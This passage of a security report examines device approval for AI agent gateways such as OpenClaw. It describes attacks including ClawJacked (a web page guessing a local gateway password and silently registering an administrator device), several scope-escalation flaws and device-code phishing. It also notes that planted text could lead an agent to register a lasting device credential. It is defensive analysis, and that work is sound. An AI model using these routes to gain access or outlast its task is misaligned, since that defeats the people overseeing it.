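2. The gateway sends a one-time value. The server signs it, together with the role and permissions it wants. A recording of an earlier connection is useless because the value changes each time. The server must also pass the gateway's ordinary login check.
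3. The gateway does not recognise the ID, so it creates a pairing request, which expires after five minutes. The server keeps trying to connect, at most 30 seconds apart.
4. An administrator reads the request and approves it.
5. The gateway issues a device token, an access token for this device in this role.
6. When the server next connects, the gateway compares the commands it offers with those already approved. There are none yet, so the gateway creates a second request and blocks every command.
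7. The administrator approves the commands, and the agent can use them.

In step 4 the administrator has to enter the exact number of the request. If the device tries again with a different key, role or set of permissions, the gateway replaces the request with one that has a new number. This prevents the administrator from reading one request and approving another. An approval command without a number only displays the newest request, according to OpenClaw.

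Before version 2026.3.31, the first approval made all of a node's commands available. Commands now need a separate request, which stays open with no time limit until somebody decides, the node offers different commands or the node leaves. Nair could find a three-week-old request for shell access and no longer know why anyone wanted it. The risk is modest because the request grants nothing while it is pending and the machine has already passed the first approval.

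Two more checks apply after both approvals. The gateway has lists of allowed and forbidden commands, and the node has rules about which shell commands need a person's permission. By default, the node's rules allow every shell command without permission. An administrator who approves shell access on a default installation therefore lets the agent run almost anything on that machine without further approval. It is safer to tighten the node's rules first.

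### What the approver must be allowed to do

OpenClaw divides the permissions of control devices into ten scopes. Five of them matter most for device approval.

| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `operator.read` | Reading status, conversations, logs and stored audit records |
| `operator.write` | Sending orders, using tools and passing ordinary commands to nodes |
| `operator.approvals` | Answering requests to approve a command |
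| `operator.pairing` | Listing, approving and removing devices |
| `operator.admin` | Everything above, plus settings, updates and high-risk approvals |

An approver needs different scopes for different requests:

| Request | Scopes the approver needs |
|---|---|
| A control device | `operator.pairing` and every scope the device asks for, or `operator.admin` |
| A node | `operator.admin` |
| A node's ordinary commands | `operator.pairing` and `operator.write` |
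| A node's sensitive commands, such as running shell commands, relaying a browser or changing approval rules | `operator.pairing` and `operator.admin` |

Under these rules, nobody can grant a control device more access than they have themselves. Someone who steals a read-only phone cannot use it to approve a second phone with write access. A device that connects with its own token and lacks `operator.admin` can manage only its own entry, even if it has the pairing scope.

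The scopes are broad, though. For example, `operator.read` lets a device read every audit record the gateway stores, so a company that restricts who may read its logs has to consider every phone with that scope. OpenClaw describes scopes as guardrails within one trusted group and advises people who don't trust each other to use separate gateways.

### Wider access, new keys and removal

If an approved phone requests more scopes, the gateway keeps the old approval and creates a new request that shows the requested access beside the current access. A node that adds a command can keep using its old commands while the new one awaits approval. A changed public key also needs approval, because the key is the gateway's evidence that the device is the same one. The gateway automatically approves changes to a device's name or system version for trusted programs on its own computer, but remote devices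 and browsers need a new approval.

By default, a trusted connection from the gateway's own computer receives wider roles and scopes without a prompt. OpenClaw's *Pairing* states that an approved device never gets broader access "silently", which is true of remote devices but not of these local connections.

An administrator can replace a device's token, revoke its token for one role or remove the device. Removing a node disconnects it and cancels its queued requests. Work that has already started may finish, so anyone who removes a stolen laptop should also stop the tasks it began.

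The pairing documentation mentions no expiry date for device tokens. A phone that the company approved in January could still have access in December, after its owner has sold it. If an employee loses a phone, only an administrator using another device can remove it, so a company should not keep its only administrator access on one phone. It should also change the shared password if the lost phone had a copy, because removing the device does not change the password.

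### Four routes without a prompt

OpenClaw can also admit a device without asking anyone for approval at the time. Two of the ways it does this use SSH, the standard encrypted protocol for logging in to another computer and running commands there.

| Route | Evidence in place of a person's answer | Default | What the gateway approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same computer | A loopback connection with no sign that another program relayed it | On | The device, wider roles and scopes, and usually a node's first set of commands |
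| SSH check | The gateway logs in to the node over SSH and finds the same device ID and public key | On | A new node and its first set of commands |
| Trusted address range | The connection comes from an address on the operator's list | Off | A new node, but none of its commands |
| Setup code or link | The device presents a one-time secret that an administrator created within the last ten minutes | Works only after an administrator creates one | A phone, with full administrator access by default, or a node and its first set of commands |

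The first row also includes the SSH route, because a user can forward a connection through SSH to the gateway's computer, where it looks local.

*Pairing* also says that device approval "remains manual by default", but this leaves out the first two routes. To have a person approve every device, the operator has to switch off the same-computer route and the SSH check, leave the address list empty and avoid setup codes.

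#### Setup codes

A setup code comes closest to real prior consent. An administrator creates it specifically to add a device, chooses full or limited access, and usually scans it with the phone a moment later. Official OpenClaw apps whose details match then connect without another approval prompt.

But the administrator consents to whichever device presents the code first. The gateway can send the code through a Telegram chat, and anyone else with access to that chat could use it first. Because the code works only once, Nair's own phone would then fail to connect, which is a useful warning if Nair recognises what the failure means.

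The consent also covers more than it used to. In an earlier version of the page, OpenClaw told users to review the phone's request after it presented the code, and the code could not grant administrator rights. The current version skips that review for official apps and marks full access as "recommended", though phones get only limited access over an unencrypted local network. Limited access seems the better choice for most phones, since users can still give orders and approve commands from them.

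Setup links for nodes deserve more caution because they also approve shell access when a node offers it. Under the node's default rules, pasting one command can therefore let the agent run shell commands without further approval. The person who pastes it gives informed consent only if they know this.

#### The SSH check

The SSH check is good evidence that the gateway's operator controls the new machine. The gateway must already recognise the machine's SSH key and be able to log in to the machine without a person's help, and the machine must normally connect from a private network address. Another computer on the same network cannot pass because it lacks the matching device key.

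According to the documentation, a matching key proves "the same claim a manual capability approval asserts", that the node runs under the operator's account on the operator's own machine. But an operator can own a machine without wanting an agent to run commands on it. Nair's company might have given the gateway's account SSH access to the production server only for backups. If a colleague later started OpenClaw's node program there under that account, perhaps to try it out, the agent would get access to production. The colleague would have chosen to start the program, but neither the gateway's administrator nor anyone else would have reviewed the agent's request for access.

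#### Location alone

The other two routes base trust on where a connection comes from. An address range is weak evidence of who is using a machine, because any computer that gets an address in the range qualifies. OpenClaw limits the risk by leaving this route off by default. When it is on, it accepts only new nodes, and a person must still approve their commands.

The same-computer route is much more permissive, although it also relies mainly on location as evidence. OpenClaw justifies this by saying that anyone with ordinary access to the computer could already read the gateway's shared password. That argument is fair for a laptop with one user, but weaker for a shared computer or for SSH accounts that are only allowed to forward connections. The documentation suggests turning the route off in those cases.

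If the agent runs shell commands on the gateway's own computer, the programs it starts connect from the same place as its owner. Planted text might then cause the agent to register a new device, whose credential would outlast the task. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox or requiring approval for local devices reduces this risk.

OpenClaw records how it approved each device, with separate labels for the same-computer, SSH and address-range routes. An administrator can use these labels to find devices that nobody reviewed, though older records may not have them.

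### The OAuth device flow

OAuth is a family of standards that lets a person give a program access to an account without telling it the password. *OAuth 2.0 Device Authorization Grant* (Denniss, Bradley and colleagues, 2019), also known as RFC 8628, defines a version for televisions, printers and other devices on which it is hard to type.

1. The device asks an authorization server for access and can list the scopes it wants.
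2. The server returns a long device code, a short user code, a web address and a time limit. The standard's example uses the user code WDJB-MJHT and a limit of 30 minutes.
3. The device displays the address and the user code.
4. A person opens the address on a phone or computer, signs in, enters the code and accepts or declines.
5. Meanwhile the device sends its device code to the server every five seconds or so. Once the person has accepted, it receives an access token.

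The OAuth device flow has two advantages over OpenClaw's manual approval. The person signs in, so the server can identify the account granting access. The user code also links the request to a particular screen, whereas an OpenClaw administrator has to recognise the device by its name, address or ID. OpenClaw protects better against stolen tokens because the device has to sign each new connection, which the OAuth flow does not itself require.

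The flow's main weakness is that anyone can start it. An attacker can request a code on their own device and email it to someone, asking them to enter it. Denniss and colleagues recommend that the server tell people they are authorising a device, show information about the device and ask them to confirm that they have it with them. When a QR code fills in the user code automatically, the server should display the code and ask whether the device shows the same one. None of these steps is mandatory. OpenClaw's setup codes go from an administrator to the new device, so an attacker would have to obtain a code rather than send one.

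A stranger who guesses a user code can also approve the request with their own account. If the device is a television, the attacker gains little, because it would play films at the attacker's expense. If it is an agent's node, the result could be serious, because the new machine would be linked to the attacker's account and might accept commands from it. According to the standard, the approving account can control the device in some uses.

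### Claude Code from a phone

Claude Code's Remote Control feature lets a person follow and steer an agent on their own computer from a phone or browser. The messages pass through Anthropic's servers. By default, a new phone needs only to be signed in to the person's account. On Team and Enterprise plans, an organisation's owner has to enable Remote Control first.

Trusted Devices, a beta setting that is off by default, adds a check on the device. Each phone, browser or desktop app must enrol its own key, which it can do only shortly after a full sign-in. After that, the user's sign-in must be no more than 18 hours old, but the user can renew an older one with a fingerprint, a face scan or a passkey. The computer that runs Claude Code gets its credential automatically when the developer signs in.

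| | OpenClaw, manual request | OAuth device flow | Claude Code with Trusted Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | An administrator | The account holder, on another device | The account holder, on the new device |
| Time allowed | 5 minutes for the device, no limit for its commands | Set by the server | A short period after a full sign-in |
| How long access lasts | No stated end | Depends on the token | Ends if the device does not renew its credential |
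| How to end it | An administrator removes the device | Outside the standard | The user removes the device, or an administrator signs the user out everywhere |

Anthropic limits how long a device stays trusted better than OpenClaw does. An unused phone eventually loses its credential, and a stolen one needs a new check of the user's presence within 18 hours. But the account holder enrols a new device without confirmation from an older device or an administrator, so somebody who could complete the full sign-in with stolen credentials could presumably enrol one too. Sessions already running when a company turns the setting on stay unprotected until they end, so the company should restart them.

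### What an approver needs to know

An informed approver knows which device the request is for, who it belongs to, what it will be allowed to do, for how long, and how to revoke the approval. The table compares two hypothetical requests to let a phone control the company's agent.

| Question | Poor request | Better request |
|---|---|---|
| Which device? | "Priya's iPhone" | An iPhone that is now showing the code 418 302 |
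| Whose is it? | No answer | Priya Nair, who signed in two minutes ago |
| What may it do? | "Full access" | Read all conversations and logs, give orders and approve commands, but not change settings or add devices |
| For how long? | No answer | Until 31 March, or until 30 days pass without use |
| How to undo it? | No answer | Remove it on the Devices page, then stop any tasks it started |

OpenClaw's approval panel for Mac answers the third question well. It keeps all the requested access visible and highlights shell commands and administrator rights. It shows the device's name, platform and network address, with the full identity under "Details". The name is weak evidence because a node reports its own name, so an attacker could also choose "Priya's iPhone". An experimental OpenClaw feature for inviting nodes addresses this by having the owner compare a six-digit code before approving.

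The panel's documentation mentions neither an end date nor instructions for removal. Any system based on device keys also has trouble establishing who owns a device, since a key identifies a phone and not the person holding it. When a company assigns roles to named people, OpenClaw stops giving control devices reusable device tokens if they sign in through a personal identity, because such a token is not tied to a person and could be used to get around the limits on a person's role.

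Approving a sender can also grant more access than the administrator intended. People can message an OpenClaw agent through services such as Telegram and WhatsApp. Under the pairing policy, an unknown sender receives an eight-character code, valid for an hour, which an administrator has to approve. If the installation has no owner yet and the administrator approves the first sender from the command line, that sender also becomes the owner and can approve commands and change the configuration. The web page offers ownership as a separate choice, which is better because an administrator may want to let a colleague ask questions without handing over the installation.

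### Whether people read the request

The Coalition for Secure AI warns that people get used to permission prompts. Its warning is about prompts for an agent's actions, but it plausibly applies to device requests too. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. Neither OpenClaw's nor Anthropic's device documentation gives figures on how often people refuse a request or how long they look at it.

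Device requests should be rare, which is an advantage over requests to run a command. Most people probably add a phone or computer a few times a year, while an agent can ask about commands dozens of times a day. The advantage disappears if a program creates a new key every time it starts. OpenClaw describes this problem with Paperclip, a program whose agents connect to the gateway and may need a new approval after each restart. Letting Paperclip keep its key fixes this. For temporary programs on the gateway's own computer, OpenClaw silently approves each new key and later deletes old entries. This avoids repeated prompts, but it also means that no person decides whether to approve the key.

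OpenClaw's developers have also guarded against accidental approvals. Pressing Return in the Mac panel does not approve anything, and Command-Return works only when the panel shows a single request. "Approve All" covers only the requests on display, so it cannot admit one that arrives just as the administrator clicks. However, an administrator can still approve several devices at once without reading about any of them.

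Comparing a code requires more attention, because the person has to look at the new device. Typing the code would probably work better than pressing a button to confirm that two codes match, since people can press the button without checking. Neither method helps if an attacker is on the phone with the person and reads out the right code. Anthropic's fingerprint and face checks make it harder for a thief to use the phone, but they don't show whether its owner has read the request.

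## How device approval has failed and been repaired

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes how a website could take over an OpenClaw agent on a visitor's own computer. OpenClaw's gateway limited password guesses, logged failed ones and required a person to approve new devices, but it applied none of these controls to connections from the same computer. The attack, which became known as ClawJacked, could therefore get past all three.

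### Why a web page looked like a local program

By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts only loopback connections, which appear to come from the computer it runs on. This blocks strangers on the internet but not the user's web browser, which runs on that computer and executes code from sites the user visits.

Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading data from another unless the second site permits it. Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, explains that this protection does not cover WebSockets, the long-lived connections that OpenClaw's gateway uses. The browser only adds an Origin header naming the page's site and leaves the receiving program to check it.

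The gateway checked this header only when the caller identified itself as OpenClaw's web dashboard or chat page. Its developers saw no need to check phone apps and command-line programs, which don't run in a browser. But callers chose their own label, so a hostile page could avoid the check by sending a different one.

The gateway decided whether a connection was local by checking only its network address. A web page's code runs inside the owner's browser, so its connection has the same address as one from a program the owner installed. The address correctly showed where the code was running, but not who had written it.

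Whether a public page could contact the local computer also depended on the browser. In early 2026, Chrome and Edge asked users for permission first, unless the page used a WebSocket. Firefox's prompt covered WebSockets, but by default only for people who had chosen strict tracking protection. Safari blocked these connections from encrypted pages.

| Control | Normal rule | Connection from the same computer |
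|---|---|---|
| Limit on password guesses | 10 in 60 seconds, then a five-minute lockout | No limit |
| Log | Failed guesses recorded | Failed guesses not recorded |
| Device approval | A person approves each new device | Automatic approval, with no prompt |

After guessing the password, the page could register as a trusted device with administrator rights. According to Luz, it could then read past conversations, give the agent orders, create scheduled jobs and change the rules on which commands need a person's permission. It could also approve further devices, which would probably let the attacker back in after the owner changed the password. The gateway did conceal stored keys when it displayed its configuration. Oasis Security demonstrated the whole attack from an unrelated website, and the user saw no sign of it on the screen.

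### What the missing limit changed

Luz measured more than 300 guesses a second from a page in a browser. A million guesses take about 56 minutes at 300 a second and about 69 days at the normal limit of ten a minute.

| Passwords on the attacker's list | At 300 guesses a second | At 10 guesses a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Under a second | 10 minutes |
| 10,000 | 33 seconds | 17 hours |
| 100,000 | 5.6 minutes | 7 days |
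| 1,000,000 | 56 minutes | 69 days |

The right-hand column assumes that the attacker stays just within the limit. An attacker who triggered the five-minute lockout after every ten guesses would need about 11 months to make all one million guesses. The page also has to stay open throughout the attack, and although people often leave a tab open for an hour, they hardly ever do so for 69 days.

The limit makes little difference for very weak or very strong passwords. A password among the 100 most common would be guessed within ten minutes even with the limit. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight random lower-case letters, so trying them all would take 22 years even at 300 guesses a second. The exemption mattered for the passwords in between, which probably include most that people make up themselves.

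A log of failed guesses might have alerted the owner, but only if somebody read it or software raised an alarm. An hour of guessing at full speed produces over a million failures. A structured entry in the Flight Recorder takes 476 bytes, so logging each failure separately would fill about half a gigabyte. It would be better to write one entry a minute with the number of failures.

Privacy Guides' *“ClawJacked” Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Take Control of OpenClaw* criticises the developers for dropping the rate limit and the approval prompt while keeping the password, which it says reduced security for almost no gain. The criticism of the missing limit is fair, because no person mistypes a password hundreds of times a second. The developers may have wanted to prevent a local program with an outdated password from locking out the owner. But a one-second delay after each failure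 would also have prevented lockouts, and a million guesses would then have taken more than 11 days. Dropping the prompt is easier to defend, because it saves users real work.

### How serious it was

Oasis Security's summary says that any website could silently take full control of a developer's agent, with no user interaction. OpenClaw's developers call the flaw "serious, but conditional" in their advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) republishes. They list four conditions, all of which must hold:

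- The gateway accepts loopback connections, as it does by default.
- It uses a password. (The alternative is a long random token, which nobody could guess.)
- The user opens a page that the attacker controls.
- The password is weak enough to guess.

The two accounts agree on the facts. Oasis Security's scenario starts with a password-protected gateway and a visit to a malicious site, although its summary leaves out the password. Both parties have an interest in how serious the problem appears, since Oasis sells software for controlling what agents can access and the project benefits from reassuring users. Two of the four conditions are easy to meet, because one is the default setting and the other is ordinary web browsing. Protection depended mostly on whether the gateway used a password or a token, and on how strong the password was. Neither account estimates how many users had a weak password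 or reports an attack outside the laboratory.

The official scores also differ, with OSV giving 7.5 out of ten under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and 5.7 under version 4.0. The higher score assumes a remote attacker with no existing access who needs the victim to do something, such as open a page. The lower one assumes an attacker who already has some access to the computer, and no loss of confidential data. The higher score fits the demonstration better, because the attacking page came from outside and could read conversations.

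### The three fixes and a mistaken identifier

OpenClaw's developers released version 2026.2.25 within 24 hours of the report. It made three changes:

1. The gateway checks the Origin header on all direct WebSocket connections from browsers, whatever kind of program the caller claims to be.
2. It limits failed logins from browsers even when they come from the same computer.
3. It no longer silently approves new devices that connect from a browser, except for OpenClaw's own dashboard.

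Each change blocks a different step of the attack, so the attack can stay blocked even if one of them fails. The advisory does not mention recording failed guesses, so the logging fault may have remained after the other two were fixed. It also describes the new limit only for browsers, which suggests that other programs on the computer kept their exemption. The update would not remove a device that an attacker had already registered, so anyone who used a password on an earlier version should check the list of approved devices as well as updating.

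Two of the repairs had gaps. The first change still allowed connections forwarded by a trusted proxy, a separate program that can sign users in before they reach the gateway. On 12 March, OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) reported that web pages could bypass the Origin check in this setup and obtain administrator access. Until version 2026.3.31, attackers could also get around the password limit with fake device tokens, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026).

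Some reports give ClawJacked the wrong CVE number, the identifier for a publicly known flaw in a shared international catalogue. The correct number is CVE-2026-32025, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) matches to the project's advisory. The mistaken reports use CVE-2026-25253, which belongs to an earlier flaw. In that flaw, OpenClaw took a gateway address from a link and connected to it without asking, sending the user's token, according to *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The two are easy to confuse because the earlier flaw also worked through the browser and also affected gateways that accept only loopback connections, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* points out.

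An administrator who looked up the wrong number might think version 2026.1.29 was safe because it fixed the earlier flaw, but that version was still vulnerable to ClawJacked.

### Nobody may grant more than they hold

On 3 March, the day the ClawJacked advisory became public, OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026) described the flaw that let an unapproved device claim administrator rights with the shared password. It affected versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24. The release that fixed ClawJacked also made approval compulsory for such devices. On the affected versions, a prompt for new local devices would probably not have stopped ClawJacked, because once the page had guessed the password, it could have claimed administrator rights without waiting for approval.

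The second flaw was in the approval itself. Suppose Priya Nair's phone has the `operator.pairing` scope, which lets Nair add colleagues' phones, but doesn't have `operator.admin`. Another phone requests `operator.admin`, and Nair approves it with the chat command `/pair approve`. The gateway should reject the approval, because approvers should not be able to grant a scope they don't have. Until version 2026.3.28, it granted the scope. According to GCVE's *GHSA-HC5H-PMR3-3497* (2026), this happened because the command did not pass the approver's scopes to the function that was supposed to check them.

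GitLab's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) rates this flaw 9.9 out of ten. That is high for an attack that requires an account with pairing rights, but it makes sense for a company that gives most staff limited devices, because a single device with the pairing scope could have undone all those limits. Someone who owns every device and has administrator rights on each would hardly have been affected.

The rule that the gateway should have applied is simple to state. If A is the set of scopes the approver holds and R is the set the new device requests, the gateway may approve only if

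R ⊆ A,

which means that every scope in R is also in A. Nair's phone holds reading and pairing, the new phone requests reading and administration, and administration is not in A. (`operator.admin` counts as holding every scope.)

Applying the rule everywhere proved much harder. OpenClaw's developers had already added the comparison to the main approval function in version 2026.3.22, according to Averlon's *GHSA-hf68-49fm-59cq*, but the chat command reopened the gap. OSV's *CVE-2026-33577* (2026) describes a missing scope check in the approval of nodes, the machines that run commands for the agent. Related errors affected connections without a device (Mondoo's *GHSA-rqpp-rjj8-7wv8*), setup codes (Mondoo's *GHSA-gg9v-mgcp-v6m7*) and devices that pair again (OSV's *CVE-2026-53852*, 2026).

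| Route to more access | What the gateway failed to check | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Shared password, no device | Whether anyone had granted the scopes the caller claimed | 2026.3.12 |
| Main approval function | The approver's own scopes | 2026.3.22 |
| Setup code | The role and scopes the code was meant for | 2026.3.22 |
| Chat command | The approver's own scopes | 2026.3.28 |
| Approval of a node | The approver's own scopes | 2026.3.28 |
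| Pairing a known device again | Whether a request with no scopes should restore broad ones | 2026.4.25 |

A caller with only the pairing scope could also gain more rights without adding a new device. It could ask the gateway to replace the token of a device that an administrator had already approved, and receive a new token with that device's full rights. Averlon's *GHSA-4jpw-hj22-2xmc* rates this flaw ten out of ten for severity, because the caller could then loosen the approval rules on connected machines and run commands there. The rule therefore has to cover replacing a credential as well as issuing one.

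In July, GitLab's *GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5* (2026) reported that people who were allowed to message an agent, but did not own it, could create setup codes without holding any pairing scope. A setup code approves a device in advance, so creating one should require the same rights as approving the device.

The repeated failures suggest a weakness in the design, because the check relied on every route to supply the right information. The chat command supplied no scopes for the approver, and the gateway apparently treated their absence as no limit. The empty list in the re-pairing flaw had a similar effect. A safer design sends every grant through one function, which refuses the grant if the caller's scopes are missing. If a developer forgets to pass them, the command never works and users soon report it, whereas a command that grants too much can go unnoticed for months.

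### When a person approves the attacker's device

The rule against granting more than one holds gives no protection when somebody with full authority approves the wrong device. In device-code phishing, an attacker brings this about through the OAuth device flow, the genuine procedure for approving a device with a short code. FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) warned the public about it in May. The attack works like this:

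1. The attacker starts a sign-in on their own computer, and Microsoft's server returns a code.
2. The attacker sends the code to the victim in an email that looks like an invitation to open a shared document.
3. The victim opens the real Microsoft page, enters the code and completes the usual second check, such as a prompt on their phone.
4. The server sends an access token and a refresh token to the attacker's computer. A refresh token obtains new access tokens, so the attacker can stay signed in without a password.

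Checking the web address, as users are usually advised to do, does not help here because the address is genuine. The message also contains the code, so the victim can type it correctly without ever seeing the device.

Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) traces one campaign back to August 2024. Its targets included governments, non-governmental organisations and many industries. Microsoft found no flaw in its own code, and the servers did follow the standard. Codes normally expire after 15 minutes, which is a problem for attackers who send thousands of emails and wait for replies. A campaign that Microsoft's researchers observed in 2026 got around this limit by generating codes automatically on demand, according to Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover*.

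Criminals can now rent the whole operation. *A real Microsoft page, a real code, and a stranger* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a service called EvilTokens cost $1,500 plus $500 a month. In seven months its customers got into more than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. Its AI assistant read the stolen mail to work out who approves payments. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) announced in September that the company and its partners had disrupted the service.

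The attacks continued. ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress tracked one operation that registered 468 devices to 326 Microsoft 365 accounts at 305 organisations in November alone. The attackers used the stolen tokens to enrol their own devices in the victims' organisations. These devices kept working after a password reset because their credentials did not depend on the password.

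Such counts are better evidence than the growth rates that security companies publish. Okta's *Device code phishing* cites a Push Security finding of a 15-fold increase since the start of 2026, and Information Age's *Australian Microsoft users warned of code phishing threat* cites a later Push Security figure of 37.5-fold. Both suggest a steep rise, but a large multiple can start from a very small number.

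#### Coding agents

Most of these attacks targeted email and documents. *The risks of device code authentication for AI coding agents* (Oren and Edry, 2026) reports laboratory research at Microsoft showing that the technique can also be used against coding agents, with GitHub Copilot CLI as the example. Oren and Edry note that it applies to any program that signs in with the device flow. Their research does not show that criminals are using it against agents.

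Developers may be easier to deceive than other staff because they routinely enter device codes. *Device Code Phishing and Your Codex CLI* (2026) lists GitHub's, Microsoft's and Amazon's command-line tools, along with OpenAI's Codex, among the programs that offer these codes for machines without a browser. A developer who has just started an agent on a remote server expects to see a code, so an attacker's message that arrives at that moment looks like the next step in signing in.

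Rate limits and action logs do little against this attack. The attack needs only one approval, so a limit on attempts never takes effect. The log records the sign-in, but under the legitimate user's name and with a successful second check.

### Blocking the device flow, and what that costs

The FBI advises organisations to block the device flow for everyone and allow exceptions only where the business needs them. This is the most effective defence, because an attacker's code does not work if the server rejects device codes for that account. Walton (2026) recommends much the same in *Revisiting sound guidance*, but would also restrict the exceptions to specific approved devices.

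Blocking device codes mainly affects people who work with servers, and agents that run there. A machine without a browser needs another way to sign in, and an unattended agent may stop working when its old credential expires. The FBI therefore tells organisations to find out who uses the flow before they block it, and warns them not to lock out their emergency accounts. If a company's developers all depend on device codes, it may end up exempting the people an attacker would most like to reach. Those developers would do better to open the ordinary sign-in page on a laptop and pass the result to the server over SSH, where the tool supports this.

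Stronger sign-in methods don't stop device code phishing by themselves. Passkeys and hardware security keys stop a fake page from collecting a password, but in this attack the page is real and the victim uses the key willingly. Huntress' *What is Device Code Phishing?* notes that enabling these methods does not turn off the device flow, which an administrator has to block separately.

Where device-code sign-in has to stay on, monitoring can shorten an attack. IMDA's *AI-Enabled Device Code Phishing Campaign* (2026), from Singapore's communications regulator, suggests reviewing these sign-ins for unusual locations, applications and newly registered devices. A company with few legitimate device-code sign-ins can investigate each one, but in a company with hundreds a day, an attacker's is much harder to spot, particularly if it comes through an ordinary home connection.

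Cleaning up takes more than a new password. Walton says the company must explicitly revoke the victim's sessions, and IMDA says to revoke refresh tokens too. If the attacker has enrolled a device, the company also has to delete it, and ThreatRoundup advises doing so before the password reset. For a coding agent, it would also be wise to check for scheduled tasks, new access keys and changes to code, because these can remain after every token is revoked.

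### The exemption that remains

OpenClaw no longer silently approves web pages from other sites, but the same-computer route is still on by default for programs outside the browser.

The argument for continuing to approve local tools automatically is that prompting the owner would be less convenient and no more secure. Programs under the owner's account can already read the shared password, and an owner who had to approve every local tool would soon stop reading the requests, including the occasional one from a stranger's phone.

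This argument is more persuasive for a first connection than for wider access. In March, GitLab's *GHSA-fqw4-mph7-2vr8* (2026) rated the severity of a flaw at nine out of ten because a local device with read-only access could reconnect with the shared password and silently gain administrator rights. OpenClaw's documented default today allows something very similar for local programs outside the browser, but OpenClaw now describes this as intended and lets operators turn it off.

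The default also makes an exception to the rule that nobody may grant more access than they have. A read-only program on the gateway's computer can become an administrator without approval from anyone who has administrator rights. OpenClaw's defence has to be that every program running under the owner's account already has the owner's powers. If so, administrators who assign read-only scopes to local programs should know that these scopes guard against mistakes but not attacks.

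The `autoApproveLocal` setting controls the exemption. Turning it back on needs some care, because as soon as the node reconnects, the gateway may approve a first set of commands that a person had earlier rejected.

A default between these two would automatically approve a new local program with limited access and ask a person before giving it administrator access. Most local tools would still connect as smoothly as they do now. But an approval prompt gives little protection against a program that can read the password file. Running an agent's shell commands under a separate user account that cannot open the gateway's files is stronger protection.

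## How the controls are tested and how widely they are in place

For several releases, OpenClaw's main approval function checked the approver's scopes, but its chat command did not. A test of the main function would have passed the whole time. Tests of logs and rate limits can miss gaps in the same way, because each control may work on the route tested but not on others.

NIST's guide to assessing security controls, SP 800-53A, describes three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing the system. The first two can establish that a company meant to log every action, but only a test shows whether it does. Each test also needs an action that should succeed, because otherwise a gateway that isn't running would pass every test of whether it refuses calls.

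### Comparing the log with a second record

To test a log, the tester has the agent carry out a list of harmless actions and then looks for each one in the log. The list alone is a poor basis for comparison, because an agent may skip a step or do it twice. A record from the operating system or the target service shows which actions really happened. The share that the log captured is

C = (actions in both records) / (actions in the independent record).

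*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the action coverage rate. Its second measure, record fidelity, is the share of necessary fields that an investigator can recover from an entry. A log that shows every database call but omits the queries and results would have full coverage but low fidelity, and would not help anyone find out what the agent had deleted.

Suppose Priya Nair's company has its database agent carry out 200 test actions and finds 194 of them in the log.

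| Route | Actions that happened | Actions in the log | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database tool, through the gateway | 130 | 130 | 100% |
| File tool, through the gateway | 64 | 64 | 100% |
| Shell script that connects directly to the database | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| All routes | 200 | 194 | 97% |

The log misses all six actions on the third route, shell scripts. If it had lost six actions at random, the chance of losing exactly these six would be about one in 82 billion. The 97% capture rate therefore depends on how the tester happened to divide the actions among the routes. If the agent later did half its work through shell scripts, the same log would capture 50%. The company should require a minimum capture rate on every route and ignore the average.

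Agents can quickly move most of their actions to a new tool. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, gave an agent a batch tool that runs many operations from one script. The agent sent 85.6% of its 1,283 actions through the tool, and a second model sent 97% of its own. The experiment's logs recorded the text of each script in a single entry, without separate entries for the operations in it. A company that tested its log before adding such a tool would have to test it again.

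Each route also needs enough test actions. If the log captures all six actions on a route, the true rate of loss could still be as high as 39%, because a route that bad would pass the test one time in 20. Ruling out a loss of more than 5% with the same confidence takes 59 actions, all of them logged. Spot checks are even weaker, since a tester who checked only 20 of the 200 actions, chosen at random, would have a 53% chance of finding none of the six missing ones.

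This arithmetic assumes that the log loses entries independently. When a logging service crashes, it loses consecutive entries, so the tester should also restart the service partway through the test. Every test action should carry a unique marker, such as a numbered file name, because Theodoro found that matching records by what an action did can pair up two different actions that had the same effect.

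### Estimating what every log missed

In daily use, nobody has a list of known actions, and every log may have gaps. Theodoro borrowed capture-recapture, a method that estimates the size of a hidden population from the overlap between incomplete lists.

Suppose 108 actions appear both in the telemetry (the monitoring data that programs send out while they run) and in the final state of the files and databases. Another 72 appear only in the telemetry and 12 only in the final state. The telemetry therefore has 108 of the 120 actions visible in the final state, or 90%. If it also has 90% of the other actions, then its 72 come from a total of 80, and eight actions are in neither source. The general formula is

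missing = (only in A × only in B) / (in both),

which here gives 72 × 12 / 108 = 8, for a total of 200 actions.

Theodoro tested this on a live system by shutting down the log-forwarding programs for 15 to 45 seconds in each run. On average, 6.8% of the actions appeared in no log. The agents' own log gave the wrong total in every run, typically missing 62 of about 330 actions. The estimate was typically off by four. Its 95% range contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting those as failures lowers the result to just under the 90% target.

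Without the final state, the range from the two telemetry logs contained the true total in only ten of the 277 runs, because the same outage had removed the same actions from both logs.

Worse, the method can fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final state did not show. The range then contained the true total only 18.7% of the time, but was hardly wider than before. Someone therefore has to check the system's design before trusting the estimate, and Theodoro lists six conditions for that check.

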